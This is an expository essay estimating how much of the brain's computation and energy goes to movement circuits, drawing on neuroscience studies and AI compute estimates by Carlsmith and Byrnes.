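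Brain damage gives a better idea of what people can do without. According to Gordon and colleagues, strokes that affect the motor cortex typically weaken one side of the body, most severely in the hands and feet. Damage to parts of the control network can leave a person able to move but hardly doing or saying anything unprompted, which would ruin cognitive work. The foot, hand and mouth areas are therefore the best candidates for removal, and the control network is a poor one. It is unclear whether the in-between regions could be removed. The whole primary motor cortex covers only about 6 percent of the cortex, so the safest cut is somewhat smaller.

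### Movement signals all over the mouse brain

Recordings from mice make the separation much less clear. For *Single-trial neural dynamics are dominated by richly varied movements* (2019), Musall, Kaufman and colleagues filmed mice performing a task they knew well and measured activity across the cortex. Movements accounted for more of the activity than the task did, especially movements that the task didn't require. In the same year, Carsen Stringer and colleagues recorded more than 10,000 neurons in the visual cortex of mice and found that part of the neurons' activity followed what the animal was doing, even when it had nothing to look at. When images appeared, the neurons' response to them added to this activity rather than replacing it.

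*A brain-wide map of neural activity during complex behaviour* (Meshulam, Angelaki and colleagues, 2025) is the largest survey and covers most of the brain. It reports recordings by the International Brain Laboratory, in which 12 laboratories gave 139 mice the same task. An image appeared on the left or right of a screen, and the mouse had to bring it to the centre by turning a wheel with its front paws. The researchers could work out the wheel's speed from the activity of neurons in a single region for 163 of 201 regions, or 81 percent. In most regions, the activity of more than half of the neurons was also correlated with movements of the nose, paws, tongue or pupils.

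Movement signals appear in most of the brain, including the visual cortex, but they can reach regions that play no part in producing the movement. When a mouse turns a wheel, for example, the signals can spread because what it sees and feels changes, because its brain sends copies of movement commands to other regions, and because a moving animal is more alert than a still one. Meshulam and colleagues caution that the widespread signals may partly reflect a change in the state of the whole brain. They also cite experiments in which silencing a region thought to be involved in a decision made little difference to behaviour.

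In the tenth of a second before the wheel first moved, about 4 percent of all neurons fired differently depending on whether the mouse was about to turn it left or right. The analysis compared trials with the same image position, so the neurons weren't just responding to the image. They couldn't have been responding to the feeling of the wheel turning either, because it hadn't moved yet. These signals were strongest in the midbrain, hindbrain and cerebellum, and weaker across much of the cortex.

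These neurons might have been making the decision or preparing the paws to carry it out. The experiment couldn't separate the two, because the mice could answer only by turning the wheel. An AI would need to make the decision but wouldn't need to prepare a movement.

Movement doesn't explain everything in these recordings. *Anterior cingulate cortex mixes retrospective cognitive signals and ongoing movement signatures* examines a frontal region where neurons carry information about previous trials. The researchers modelled each neuron's activity from the task, the animal's posture and its movements. Posture and movement alone couldn't account for the information about the past, so the same region carries signals about both movement and memory.

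Because of this mixing, we can't subtract whole regions just because they carry movement signals. Removing a visual area to get rid of its movement signal would also remove its response to images. Neurons across the brain might still each need slightly less capacity without movement signals, but a map of brain areas wouldn't show this, and these recordings don't measure how much less they would need. The recordings also come from mice, whose cortex may mix movement with vision more than a human's does.

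### Loops through the basal ganglia

The basal ganglia look easier to divide. They receive signals from most of the cerebral cortex and send signals back, through the thalamus, mainly to the frontal lobes. In 1986, Garrett Alexander, Mahlon DeLong and Peter Strick proposed that these signals travel in at least five parallel loops. One serves body movement and another serves eye movement. The other three connect with different parts of the prefrontal and cingulate cortex, and are involved in planning, judging what is rewarding, and motivation.

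If the loops were entirely separate, an AI designer could leave out the two for the body and the eyes and keep the other three. Anatomists have found separate channels, but the channels also exchange signals, and some components serve several loops at once. In Parkinson's disease, neurons that supply the basal ganglia with dopamine die. The best-known symptoms are stiffness, tremor and slow movement, but many patients also have trouble planning or switching between tasks, and some do less on their own initiative. The dopamine supply therefore can't be assigned to movement alone.

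The loops through the basal ganglia show that the same kind of circuit can serve movement in one place and thought in another. But subtracting the motor loop barely reduces the neuron count, because the basal ganglia hold well under 1 percent of the brain's neurons.

### Brain scans of programmers and mathematicians

Programming and mathematics are much more like the work an AI would do than turning a wheel is. For *Comprehension of computer code relies primarily on domain-general executive brain regions* (2020), Ivanova, Srikant and colleagues scanned people while they read short programs and predicted the output. In one experiment, 24 people read the programming language Python. In the other, 19 adults read ScratchJr, a language for young children that uses pictures in place of text. Participants also solved problems that described the same operations in ordinary sentences.

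The researchers compared brain activity during the two kinds of problem. Both required an answer, so activity from giving one should mostly cancel out. Reading code produced more activity in the multiple-demand system, a set of frontal and parietal regions that respond to many kinds of difficult task. Of its 20 regions, 17 responded more strongly to Python than to the sentences. The brain's language regions responded weakly to Python, and no more to ScratchJr than to meaningless strings of letters. Liu's group found much the same in 15 people with at least five years of programming experience. In *Computer code comprehension shares neural resources with formal logical inference*, they report that reading code and doing formal logic activated overlapping regions.

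Four of the 20 multiple-demand regions are in the precentral gyrus, the fold of cortex that contains much of the primary motor cortex. The two on the left responded more strongly to Python than to a hard memory task, but neither did so for ScratchJr. The Python result doesn't show that the motor cortex helps people program, because the response could have come from premotor cortex, which is in the same fold, or from nearby areas that control the eyes. Ivanova and colleagues think it came from working through the problem, such as adding up numbers, rather than from understanding the code itself.

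In *Origins of the brain networks for advanced mathematics in expert mathematicians*, Amalric and Dehaene (2016) scanned 15 professional mathematicians and 15 other people with equally advanced education. Participants listened to a statement, thought about it for four seconds, and only then indicated whether it was true, false or meaningless, so the period of interest involved no reading or hand movements. In the mathematicians, thinking about mathematics activated parts of the parietal, temporal and prefrontal cortex and the cerebellum more than thinking about history or nature did. The non-mathematical statements produced more activity in a different part of the cerebellum, in Crus I.

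Other studies of mathematics find activity in areas that textbooks class as motor, such as the supplementary motor area, which lies on the inner surface of the frontal lobe and helps prepare sequences of movements. *Algebra dissociates from arithmetic in the brain semantic network* found that arithmetic activated this area more than algebra did in 30 undergraduates. In *Brain-imaging evidence for compression of binary sound sequences in human memory*, people listened to patterns made of two sounds. More complex patterns produced more activity in the supplementary motor area, the premotor cortex and the cerebellum, in places that overlapped with the network for calculation.

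These areas may put things in order, such as finger movements, sounds or the steps of a sum. Or people might be counting under their breath or tapping a finger slightly. Either way, we can't assume that the areas are idle during cognitive work. This affects how much to subtract, because the broad estimate of 20 percent includes premotor areas and the strict one doesn't.

The primary motor cortex may still be active when people program. Most of these studies report differences between two tasks, so a hand area that was equally active in both wouldn't appear in the results. Ivanova and colleagues also tested only reading short programs, and writing or debugging a large one might involve other regions. The scans are consistent with the idea that the foot, hand and mouth areas could be removed without harm, but they don't show it.

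### Thinking without being able to move

A stroke in the front part of the pons, a section of the brainstem, can cut the axons that carry commands from the motor cortex to the body. This causes locked-in syndrome, in which the person is awake but can't speak or move anything except the eyelids and, usually, the eyes up and down. Jean-Dominique Bauby, a French magazine editor, had such a stroke in 1995 and later dictated a book, *The Diving Bell and the Butterfly*. An assistant recited the alphabet, and he blinked his left eye at the letter he wanted.

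More systematic tests suggest Bauby was not unusual. In 2008, Caroline Schnakers and colleagues tested the memory, attention, language and reasoning of ten locked-in patients, who answered with their eyes. Patients whose damage was limited to the brainstem did about as well as healthy people. Further damage elsewhere in the brain probably caused the deficits the researchers found. The sample was small, and tests simple enough to answer with eye movements could miss mild problems. Even so, a person can clearly think well with almost no ability to move.

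The stroke that causes locked-in syndrome cuts the motor cortex off from the body but leaves the cortex itself in place, so the syndrome doesn't show that thinking can do without the movement circuits. Only about a million axons on each side run from the cortex down to the spinal cord. Even if the stroke had killed all the neurons they belong to, that would be about 0.002 percent of the brain's 86 billion. Neurons in the motor cortex can stay active after years of paralysis. Researchers have implanted electrodes there in paralysed people and used the activity to move a cursor or produce speech when the person tried to move or talk. Locked-in syndrome therefore lets us subtract only the brain's motor output, which accounts for hardly any of its computation.

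Motor neurone disease kills neurons in the motor cortex as well as in the spinal cord. Many patients continue to think normally, which suggests that thinking can survive the loss of at least some of the motor cortex. But the disease often spreads to other parts of the frontal and temporal lobes. About half of patients develop some change in thinking or behaviour, and roughly 10 to 15 percent develop dementia. When a patient's thinking gets worse, doctors usually can't tell how much is due to damage in the motor cortex and how much to damage elsewhere.

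Strokes in the motor cortex pose a similar problem for researchers. The artery most often involved also supplies language areas in the left hemisphere, so a patient may lose both the use of the right hand and the ability to speak. These losses come from damage to different areas, but researchers can't tell from a patient with both whether losing the hand area alone would affect thinking.

### Growing up without moving

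Bauby had moved normally for more than forty years before his stroke, so his case can't show whether a child needs to move in order to learn to think.

Children with spinal muscular atrophy are a better test of that. In this inherited disease, motor neurons in the spinal cord die, and without treatment children with the severe form never sit up unaided. In 2002, Alexander von Gontard and colleagues tested 96 children and teenagers with the disease. Their average IQ on a test of abstract reasoning was about 110, compared with 107 for their healthy brothers and sisters and 104 for other healthy children. But the group included children with milder forms of the disease, and many had been able to sit and some to walk.

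Evidence on the severe form is thinner and less encouraging. In 2017, a Brazilian team led by Graziela Polido gave 12 young children with severe spinal muscular atrophy a picture-matching task using an eye tracker. The children made more mistakes and took longer than healthy children of the same age. Lack of movement is only one possible reason. Children with the severe form often have serious trouble breathing, which can deprive the brain of oxygen, and they spend a lot of time in medical care and away from other children. The disease may also affect the brain directly. Even severely affected children usually have some movement in their eyes, face and fingers, so none of them grew up without moving at all.

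These studies suggest that abstract reasoning can develop with far less movement than most children have, which supports the idea that an AI could acquire similar abilities without ever having a body. But these children have a motor cortex, so the studies don't show that an AI could acquire those abilities without an equivalent of one.

### What blindness does to the visual cortex

People blind from birth show what can happen to cortex that never gets its usual input. In *On the role of visual experience in mathematical development*, Amalric, Denghien and Dehaene (2018) scanned three blind mathematicians as they listened to the same statements that Amalric and Dehaene had used earlier. One had lost his sight gradually between the ages of 3 and 10, another had lost his at 11, and the third had been born without eyes.

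The two who had once had sight judged 67 and 79 percent of the mathematical statements correctly, compared with an average of 63 percent for the sighted mathematicians. The man born blind got 44 percent right, when guessing would give about 33. He had studied mathematics and computer science, written a doctoral thesis on the theory of computation, and become a research engineer, so the topics may have been further from his own field. On easier geometry statements, he scored 83 percent, slightly above the sighted average of 80.

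As a group, the blind mathematicians used much the same parietal and temporal regions as the sighted ones. This was less clear in the man born blind, whose scans showed only a few small areas of activity for the harder statements, though one man is weak evidence. But Amalric and colleagues also describe a 2016 study by Kanjlia's group in which adults blind from birth were as good at arithmetic as blindfolded sighted people and used similar frontal and parietal regions.

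Experience of movement and vision might still affect how these regions first develop. *Initial organization and progressive expansion of the math-responsive brain network* found a network much like the adult one in children aged 5 to 8, so a good deal of it is in place by the time school begins. By then, most children have spent years looking at things and picking them up. The results from blind adults suggest that vision, at least, isn't essential.

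In both studies of blind people, mathematics also activated the occipital cortex, which is mostly visual in sighted people. Other researchers have found activity there when blind people process language. This activity can be necessary for reading. In 2000, Roy Hamilton and colleagues described a woman, blind from birth, who lost the ability to read Braille after strokes damaged both sides of her occipital cortex. She could still feel the dots but couldn't make out the letters.

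Blind mathematicians therefore don't show that people can do mathematics without a visual cortex. About a third of the cortex's neurons are in the occipital region, and in a blind person many of them appear to do other work. If that work is useful, removing the tissue would do harm, but it might add nothing to what the parietal and frontal regions already do. Scans can't show which is true, and one woman's difficulty with Braille doesn't settle the question for mathematics.

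The motor cortex may be flexible too, though perhaps within narrower limits. In people born without one hand, the area that would normally control the missing hand still does motor work, responding when they move other parts of the body, such as the feet or lips. Gordon and colleagues describe someone whose strokes around the time of birth destroyed large parts of the primary motor cortex on both sides, including the top third. This person still moved normally, because a smaller hand area had formed lower down in the surviving cortex.

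Such a person lacked much of the usual tissue but still had circuits for movement, because other tissue took over the job. The few people born without a cerebellum are a closer test of growing up without the tissue, and they had trouble with both movement and thought. For a system that must learn from scratch, the human evidence therefore supports leaving out the body and the eyes, but it doesn't yet justify subtracting the motor or visual cortex.

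## How is the brain's energy divided between its regions?

Scanners can measure the brain's energy use in a living person, but they can't count its neurons or synapses. If tissue that computes more also uses more energy, a region's share of the brain's energy would be a good estimate of its share of the computation.

The brain is about 2 percent of an adult's weight but accounts for about 20 percent of the energy the body uses at rest. Herculano-Houzel (2011), in *Scaling of Brain Metabolism with a Fixed Energy Budget per Neuron*, puts the human brain's consumption of glucose, its main fuel, at 468 micromoles a minute, or about 120 grams a day. Burning glucose completely at that rate releases about 22 watts, close to the usually quoted 20 watts. In early childhood, the brain uses up to half of the body's basic energy needs, according to Jamadar (2025).

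### From a scan to a rate per gram

Researchers measure glucose use by injecting a form of glucose that carries a radioactive atom. Cells absorb it like ordinary glucose but can't finish breaking it down, so it builds up inside them. A positron emission tomography (PET) scanner detects the radiation, and a mathematical model converts the build-up into a rate of glucose use, in micromoles per gram of tissue per minute.

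The classic method of measuring the brain's oxygen use gives only a total for the whole brain. The person breathes a harmless gas, and researchers track its concentration in the blood entering and leaving the brain to calculate blood flow. They then multiply the flow by the drop in oxygen between artery and vein to get the oxygen used.

Burning one molecule of glucose completely takes six molecules of oxygen. According to Herculano-Houzel's figures, a gram of human brain uses 0.31 micromoles of glucose and 0.035 millilitres (about 1.6 micromoles) of oxygen a minute. That is only about five molecules of oxygen per molecule of glucose. The two measurements come from different people, so the ratio is rough, but other studies also find that the brain takes up more glucose than its oxygen use can explain. Cells break down some glucose only partway, which needs no oxygen, and turn some into building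 materials. Partial breakdown yields about 2 molecules of ATP, the molecule that directly powers most of a cell's work, per molecule of glucose, compared with about 31 from complete burning.

### Rate times mass

A structure's energy use is its rate per gram times its mass, as long as both figures cover the same tissue. In measurements, human cortical grey matter uses about 0.40 micromoles of glucose per gram per minute. It weighs about 630 grams, so it uses about 252 micromoles a minute in total. The 1,233 grams that Azevedo and colleagues listed for the cortex include the white matter, and applying the grey matter rate to that mass gives 493 micromoles a minute, more than the whole brain uses.

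White matter uses less glucose per gram than grey matter. In 1980, Sung-Cheng Huang and colleagues used PET on healthy volunteers and found that grey matter used about 0.41 micromoles of glucose per gram per minute and white matter about 0.19. At the white matter rate, the 600 grams of white matter under the cortex would use about 114 micromoles a minute.

For the cerebellum, Herculano-Houzel gives an average energy use per neuron across several species. Multiplying it by 69 billion neurons gives 60 micromoles a minute. Subtracting all three amounts from the brain's total leaves 42 micromoles a minute for the basal ganglia, the thalamus and the brainstem, which is plausible for a mixture of neuron clusters and axon bundles.

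| Part of the brain | Mass | Glucose per gram per minute | Glucose per minute | Share of energy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cortical grey matter | 630 g | 0.40 µmol | 252 µmol | 54% |
| White matter under the cortex | 600 g | 0.19 µmol | 114 µmol | 24% |
| Cerebellum | 154 g | 0.39 µmol | 60 µmol | 13% |
| Remainder | 118 g | 0.36 µmol | 42 µmol | 9% |

These figures combine measurements from different people and decades, and the last row is a remainder, so all the errors end up in it. A 10 percent error in the cortical rate would change it by more than half. The white matter figure may be too high, because early PET scanners blurred grey and white matter together. In animals, grey matter takes up about three times as much glucose as white matter, according to *Metabolic Aspects of Neuron-Oligodendrocyte-Astrocyte Interactions*, while the activity of an enzyme that cells need to use oxygen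 differs 8- to 12-fold between the two. A threefold difference would make white matter's share about 17 percent.

The cerebellum's share, which matters most for the subtraction argument, can also be estimated from measurements in rats. In conscious rats, the cerebellum uses 20.5 micromoles of ATP per gram per minute and the cerebral cortex uses 33 to 50, according to measurements cited in *Updated energy budgets for neural computation in the neocortex and cerebellum* (Howarth, Gleeson and Attwell, 2012). A gram of rat brain uses more energy than a gram of human brain, so these rates don't apply to humans, but the ratio between them might. Karbowski (2007), in *Global and regional brain metabolic scaling and its functional consequences*, found that as brains get larger, glucose use per gram falls at nearly the same pace in most brain structures, though white matter was an exception.

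Applying the rat ratio to the human cortical rate gives the cerebellum 5 to 8 percent of the brain's energy. Herculano-Houzel's figures for energy use per neuron vary between species, and that range gives 8 to 18 percent. Counting the whole cerebellum as movement circuitry would therefore add 5 to 18 percent of the brain's energy to the movement share, compared with 80 percent of its neurons.

### Energy per neuron

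Dividing each structure's energy by its neurons gives about 0.7 billionths of a watt for the average cortical neuron and 0.04 billionths for the average cerebellar one, an 18-fold difference. These figures include the energy used by the glial cells that support each neuron, since glia take up much of the brain's glucose and pass some of the products on to neurons. The cortical figure is close to Herculano-Houzel's average across species. The cerebellar figure is derived from her average, so it can't be used to check that average. Using the rat ratio instead raises the difference to about 30- to 40-fold.

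Herculano-Houzel compared mice, rats, squirrels, macaques, baboons and humans, and found that energy use per neuron barely changes with brain size. The number of neurons in the brain varied 1,213-fold between these species, while glucose use per neuron varied only 1.4-fold and showed no relation to neuron size. This was unexpected, because larger neurons have more membrane to keep charged. She argues that the human brain uses so much energy simply because it has so many neurons.

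Her formula for a whole brain is 5.79 × 10⁻⁹ micromoles of glucose a minute for each neuron. For 86 billion neurons, it predicts 498 micromoles a minute, close to the measured 468. But the formula works only if the ratio of cerebellar neurons, which use little energy, to cortical neurons, which use more, stays roughly the same. The African elephant has 45 cerebellar neurons for each cortical one, and the whole-brain formula predicts that its brain needs about 1,490 micromoles a minute. Using her separate per-neuron figures for the two structures gives about 300, before adding white matter and the rest of the brain. Nobody seems to have measured the real figure, but the fivefold difference shows why a total neuron count is a poor guide to how energy is distributed within a brain.

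Six species are also a small sample. Some estimates, made by adding up the energy used by individual cell processes, suggest that a human neuron uses two to three times as much energy as a rat's, which is hard to reconcile with a fixed energy budget per neuron.

### Building a budget from ions

Scans measure how much energy tissue uses, but not which processes use it. Researchers estimate that breakdown by calculating how much energy each process in a neuron uses and adding up the amounts.

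Most of the cost is for pumping sodium. A neuron keeps its sodium concentration low, and the difference across its membrane powers its electrical signals. Sodium flows in when a synapse excites the cell and when the cell fires a spike. Some also leaks in between spikes, so the neuron has to keep pumping just to hold its resting potential, the voltage from which it can fire. The pumps use one ATP for every three sodium ions they remove:

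ATP used per second ≈ sodium ions entering per second ÷ 3

Smaller costs include pumping out calcium and recycling the chemicals that synapses release.

Attwell and Laughlin (2001) applied this approach to the grey matter of rodents. They estimated that, of the energy used for signalling, spikes take 47 percent, currents on the receiving side of synapses take 34 percent, and maintaining resting potentials takes 13 percent.

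The estimate for spikes was too high because it relied on data from squid. The minimum amount of sodium needed for a spike depends on the cell's membrane area and the change in voltage. If potassium flows out while sodium flows in, their effects on the voltage partly cancel, so the cell must let in extra sodium. The squid giant axon lets in about four times the minimum, and Attwell and Laughlin assumed the same for rodents. Later recordings showed that cortical neurons in mammals let in only about 24 percent more than the minimum.

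Howarth and colleagues recalculated the cortical energy budget with the new value. Spikes' share of signalling energy fell to 21 percent, while the share for synaptic currents rose to 50 percent and that for resting potentials to 20 percent. Signalling used an estimated 20.4 micromoles of ATP per gram per minute. Upkeep, such as making proteins and moving materials around the cell, takes a quarter to half of the total energy. This brings the total to 27 to 41 micromoles, which overlaps with the measured 33 to 50. The agreement is encouraging, but it is a weak test because the energy used for upkeep is so uncertain.

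### The cerebellum's expensive crowd

Howarth and colleagues had enough data on the rat cerebellum to estimate the energy use of each type of cell separately. A Purkinje cell uses about 8.2 billion molecules of ATP a second, 62 times as much as a granule cell. But the model has 274 granule cells for every Purkinje cell, so the granule cells together use 67 percent of the signalling energy and the Purkinje cells only 15 percent. An earlier paper, *The energy use associated with neural computation in the cerebellum* (Howarth, Peppiatt-Wildman and Attwell, 2009), put the Purkinje cells' share at 18 percent, so correcting the estimate of the energy used by spikes hardly changed the result.

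Humans have roughly 2,300 granule cells for each Purkinje cell, which by itself would make the Purkinje cells' share of the energy much smaller than in mice. But a human Purkinje cell also has about eleven times as much dendrite as a mouse's. If its energy use rises in proportion, granule cells would still use about three times as much energy in total as Purkinje cells.

The cerebellum's granule cells use 71 percent of their signalling energy to maintain the resting potential, which keeps them ready to fire, and only about 10 percent for spikes. The resting share is large because sodium leaks in all along an axon several millimetres long. Across the cerebellum, cell upkeep and resting potentials together take 72 percent of all energy, compared with 40 percent in the cerebral cortex.

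The budget also suggests that the cerebellum's neurons don't spike often enough to make up for its small number of synapses. The cerebellum has 11 trillion synapses and the cortex has 150 trillion, so cerebellar synapses would need to receive spikes about 14 times as often to account for half of the combined operations. The rat budgets assume that cortical neurons fire 4 times a second, so granule cells would have to fire 56 times a second. In the model, each extra spike a second uses about 0.7 micromoles of ATP per gram per minute. Firing 56 times a second would bring signalling energy to about 51 micromoles, but the whole cerebellum uses only 20.5.

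Human cortical neurons probably fire less often than a rat's, at perhaps 1.2 spikes a second, so 14 times their rate would be about 17 spikes a second. Firing at that rate would still use 23 micromoles, more than the measured total even without upkeep. These estimates apply rat energy figures to human synapse numbers, and nobody has measured granule cells' average firing rate well. Even so, the cerebellum would need a far larger energy supply, or spikes that use far less energy, to perform half of the operations.

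### Which parts of the cortex cost most?

Several lines of evidence suggest that association cortex accounts for a somewhat larger share of the cortex's energy use than of its grey matter volume, because it uses more energy per gram than average.

In 2010, Sanjeev Vaishnavi and colleagues used PET to compare glucose and oxygen use in 33 healthy adults. Some parts of the prefrontal and parietal association cortex took up much more glucose than their oxygen use could account for, while the cerebellum had little of this excess. The extra glucose may supply materials for building and changing synapses. Partial breakdown of glucose yields little ATP, so these areas produce less usable energy than a glucose scan suggests. If a fifth of an area's glucose were only partially broken down, the area would get about 19 percent less ATP than if all of it were fully broken down.

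In a 2023 study, Gabriel Castrillon and colleagues used PET and functional MRI to compare each region's energy use with how strongly its activity was connected to the rest of the brain. For a given amount of connection, association regions that expanded in human evolution used up to 67 percent more energy on signalling than sensory and motor regions. The regions that used more energy also had more receptors for neuromodulators, chemicals such as serotonin that change how readily neurons respond to other signals. Castrillon and colleagues suggest that the slow, widespread signalling of neuromodulators is a large part of why human cognition uses so much energy.

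Shokri-Kojori, Tomasi and colleagues (2019) found a similar pattern with two measures of their own in *Correspondence between cerebral glucose metabolism and BOLD reveals relative power and cost*. "Relative power" is high in regions where energy use and activity are both high, and "relative cost" is high in regions that use more energy than their activity would predict. Visual areas near the middle of the brain and the default network had the highest relative power, while the frontoparietal networks had the highest relative cost. Both studies inferred activity from blood oxygen, so they could share errors.

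Evidence from tissue is scarcer. In 2025, Eugene Mosharov and colleagues cut a frozen slice of one man's brain into 703 cubes, each 3 millimetres across, and measured the mitochondria, the structures inside cells that produce most of their ATP. Grey matter had over 50 percent more mitochondria than white matter, and those in recently evolved parts of the cortex had an especially high capacity to produce energy. The study covered only one brain and did not measure how much energy each region used.

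These differences probably don't change movement's share of the energy much. Even if all association cortex used 67 percent more energy per gram, which is more than Castrillon and colleagues claim, the 20 percent of the cortex that serves movement and touch would still use about 15 percent of the cortex's energy. *Bridging glucose metabolism and intrinsic functional organization of the human cortex* acknowledges that it is still unclear what the regional differences mean for function.

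### How little a task adds

Comparing brain scans of people moving and lying still doesn't show how much energy the brain uses for movement, because most of its energy use continues whatever a person is doing. According to Quanta Magazine's *How Much Energy Does It Take to Think* (2025), a review by Jamadar's laboratory found that a brain performing an active task used only about 5 percent more energy than one at rest. *The restless brain* similarly describes increases that are often below 5 percent, and notes that researchers first observed this small effect more than fifty years earlier.

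Energy use rises more in the areas most involved in a task, but the increase is still modest. Herculano-Houzel cites studies in which looking at something raised ATP production in the human visual cortex by 8 to 12 percent, and touch raised energy use in the touch cortex by 5 percent. By comparison, anaesthesia reduces the brain's glucose or oxygen use by about 45 percent as a person loses consciousness.

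*The restless brain* attributes 60 to 80 percent of the resting brain's energy use to signalling between neurons, though with a caution about how researchers reached that estimate. The motor cortex of someone lying still therefore uses nearly as much energy as when the person moves. Even if a task raises the brain's energy use by only 5 percent, it may involve more than 5 percent of the brain's computation, because it can change which neurons fire without much changing the total number of spikes, or use activity that was already going on.

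### Does energy measure computation?

Within a region, energy use seems to track the number of synapses fairly well. *Approximate invariance of metabolic energy per synapse during development in mammalian brains* (2012) compared glucose use with synapse density as brains matured. Both rose and fell considerably, but the energy used per synapse stayed almost constant for a given species and region. In the primate cerebral cortex, glucose use was 5,000 to 9,000 molecules per synapse per second.

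The relationship does not hold between the cortex and the cerebellum. The cerebellum uses 60 micromoles a minute. If it has 11 trillion synapses, the middle estimate, it uses three to nine times as much energy per synapse as the cortex, depending on which total is right for the cortex. Keeping granule cells ready to fire takes a lot of energy, which can explain much of the difference.

Neurons use energy both to combine signals and to send them. Levy and Calvert (2021) compare the two in *Communication consumes 35 times more energy than computation in the human cortex*. Roughly, they count a neuron's integration of its inputs as computation, and the transmission of its spikes to other cells as communication. A preprint of their paper, *Cerebral cortical communication overshadows computational energy-use*, estimates that computation uses 0.1 watts and long-distance communication uses 3.5 watts.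 These are watts of ATP, so they aren't directly comparable with the brain's 20 watts of glucose, much of which is lost as heat when cells convert glucose to ATP.

The ratio depends heavily on how the costs are divided. The first version of the work, *Computation in the human cerebral cortex uses less than 0.2 watts* (Levy and Calvert, 2020), had twice as much power for computation and a ratio just over 20. Howarth and colleagues attribute half of the cortex's signalling energy to synaptic currents, which looks incompatible with computation being such a small part of the total. But their budget is for rats, whose neurons probably fire more often than a person's, and it divides energy by physical process rather than by purpose.

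The ratio of energy used for communication to energy used for computation almost certainly varies between regions, which makes a region's share of the brain's energy a poor measure of its share of the computation. Regions with long axons use more energy to send the same signal, and granule cells use energy to maintain long axons that carry few spikes. If the ratio were the same in every region, even as high as 35 to 1, each region's share of energy would still equal its share of computation.

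Counting only the energy spent at synapses removes some of this distortion. In the rat budgets, synapses use 44 percent of the energy in the cerebral cortex and 18 percent in the cerebellum. In humans, the cerebellum uses 19 percent of the two structures' combined energy, but applying the rat fractions gives it only about 9 percent of their synaptic energy. Allowing for uncertainty in the cerebellum's energy use widens this to about 4 to 12 percent, which is within the 3 to 17 percent estimated by counting synapses. The two methods share few inputs, so their agreement is some evidence that both are roughly right.

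Computer chips have the same problem. *Dendritic nonlinearities mitigate communication costs* cites an estimate that fetching two numbers from memory can take about 64,000 times as much energy as adding them. Two programs that perform the same number of additions could therefore use very different amounts of electricity, depending on how often they fetch data. To estimate a chip's FLOP/s from its power consumption, an engineer would need to know how it moves data, and nobody knows this about the brain in enough detail.

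Carlsmith's report for Open Philanthropy uses the brain's energy only to set an upper limit on its FLOP/s. Erasing one bit of information at body temperature takes at least about 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules, so the brain's 20 watts could power at most about 7 × 10²¹ erasures a second. If each FLOP requires at least one erasure, the brain can perform no more than that many FLOP/s. The real figure is probably far lower, since Levy and Calvert estimate that a neuron's computation uses about 100 million times the physical minimum energy per bit.

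## Does an AI that does cognitive work but not movement need as much computing power as the whole brain?

An AI that does cognitive work but not movement probably needs less computing power than the whole brain, though the movement circuits are a small part of the reason. Judging by synapses, they account for roughly 6 to 20 percent of the brain's computation. Judging by neurons, they account for at most about 47 percent, because the highest estimates put 44 percent of the brain's neurons in the movement regions of the cerebellum and 3 percent in those of the cortex. Leaving them out would therefore at most halve an estimate for the whole brain, and that estimate is uncertain by much more than a factor of two. Carlsmith considers anything from 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ FLOP/s plausible, a 10,000-fold range, and thinks 10¹⁵ is more likely than not to be enough. A much larger reduction is possible if an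 AI can do cognitive work by more efficient methods than the brain uses.

### Enough and required

The 10¹⁵ figure suggests only how many FLOP/s would be enough, and the minimum may be lower. Carlsmith wants a number that would be enough for any single task the brain can perform, such as reading about a complex software problem and writing code to solve it within an hour, so the number depends on the most demanding task.

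Paul Christiano, who advised Carlsmith on the report, thought the brain might be a better guide to the minimum computing power needed than this suggests. He expected that for at least some tasks, the brain's methods are close to the most efficient possible and use most of its resources. An AI would then need nearly as much computing power as the brain to do those tasks. Carlsmith mentions the idea but doesn't investigate it. The idea wouldn't matter for an AI that only writes programs if the tasks were all physical, like chasing prey over rough ground. But if they included solving unfamiliar problems, an AI that did such work would need nearly as much computing power as the whole brain, even if it never moved.

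The brain is clearly inefficient at other tasks. Multiplying two long numbers in your head takes a great many spikes, but a computer can do it in one FLOP. In remarks from 2018 that Byrnes quotes in *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI*, Christiano said that a system much smaller than an insect's brain can play chess much better than a person. Byrnes found this plausible. He estimated that a chess program this strong needs fewer than 50 million parameters, the adjustable numbers in an artificial network that are roughly equivalent to synaptic weights. A honey bee, by comparison, has about a billion synapses.

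Christiano thought science makes better use of the human brain than chess does, but he wasn't sure how much better. He could imagine a system only as intelligent as a crow, but designed for science, easily outcompeting human scientists. Chess and multiplication can't settle this, because the brain didn't evolve to be good at them. Carlsmith suggests that recognising things like food or predators by sight is a fairer test of what neural tissue can do.

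### Using the brain's methods without its neurons

Byrnes's factor of two covers only processing that an AGI could do without. He expects a much larger reduction, perhaps a factor of 100, from programming the brain's methods directly into a computer instead of simulating the neurons that carry them out. In his analogy, a laptop can multiply two numbers directly, or it can simulate every transistor in a pocket calculator that is multiplying them. Both give the right answer, but the simulation takes far longer.

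He also gives a real example, the Super Nintendo, a games console from 1990 that ran at about 3 megahertz. In 2011, a programmer needed a PC processor running at about 3 gigahertz, a thousand times faster, to imitate it perfectly. But 25-megahertz PCs in the 1990s could already play the same games through less faithful imitations, and a player would hardly have noticed the difference.

Even without that saving, Byrnes's estimate is lower than Carlsmith's. He assumes that 100 trillion synapses each receive up to one spike a second and that each spike takes one FLOP, which gives 10¹⁴ FLOP/s. The RTX 4090, a graphics chip for gaming computers, can do about 8 × 10¹³. Byrnes therefore gave a 75 percent chance that one gaming computer from 2023 could run an AGI as good at science as the mathematician John von Neumann, once programmers had spent a few years improving the software. He doesn't justify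 the factor of 100, and nobody can test it without knowing the brain's methods.

The most serious objections to his estimate concern memory. If an AI needs one byte for each synapse, it needs 100 terabytes, thousands of times what a gaming computer holds. Byrnes replies that the brain stores far less information than its synapses could hold. He first put the total at 10 gigabytes or less, then raised the limit to 100 gigabytes after a reader reminded him of Kim Peek, an American who had reportedly memorised at least 9,000 books.

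Jacob Cannell, who commented on a draft, thought an AGI would need about 1,000 graphics chips, mainly for their memory. As Byrnes understands the objection, knowledge squeezed into less memory takes more computation to use. Byrnes answers with GPT-3, a language model from 2020 that stores its knowledge compactly. He supposes that a tenth of the cortex does similar work and takes 0.3 seconds per thought, which comes to 3 × 10¹² FLOP at his estimated rate for the brain. He estimates that one forward and backward pass through GPT-3 takes 3 × 10¹¹ FLOP, a tenth as much.

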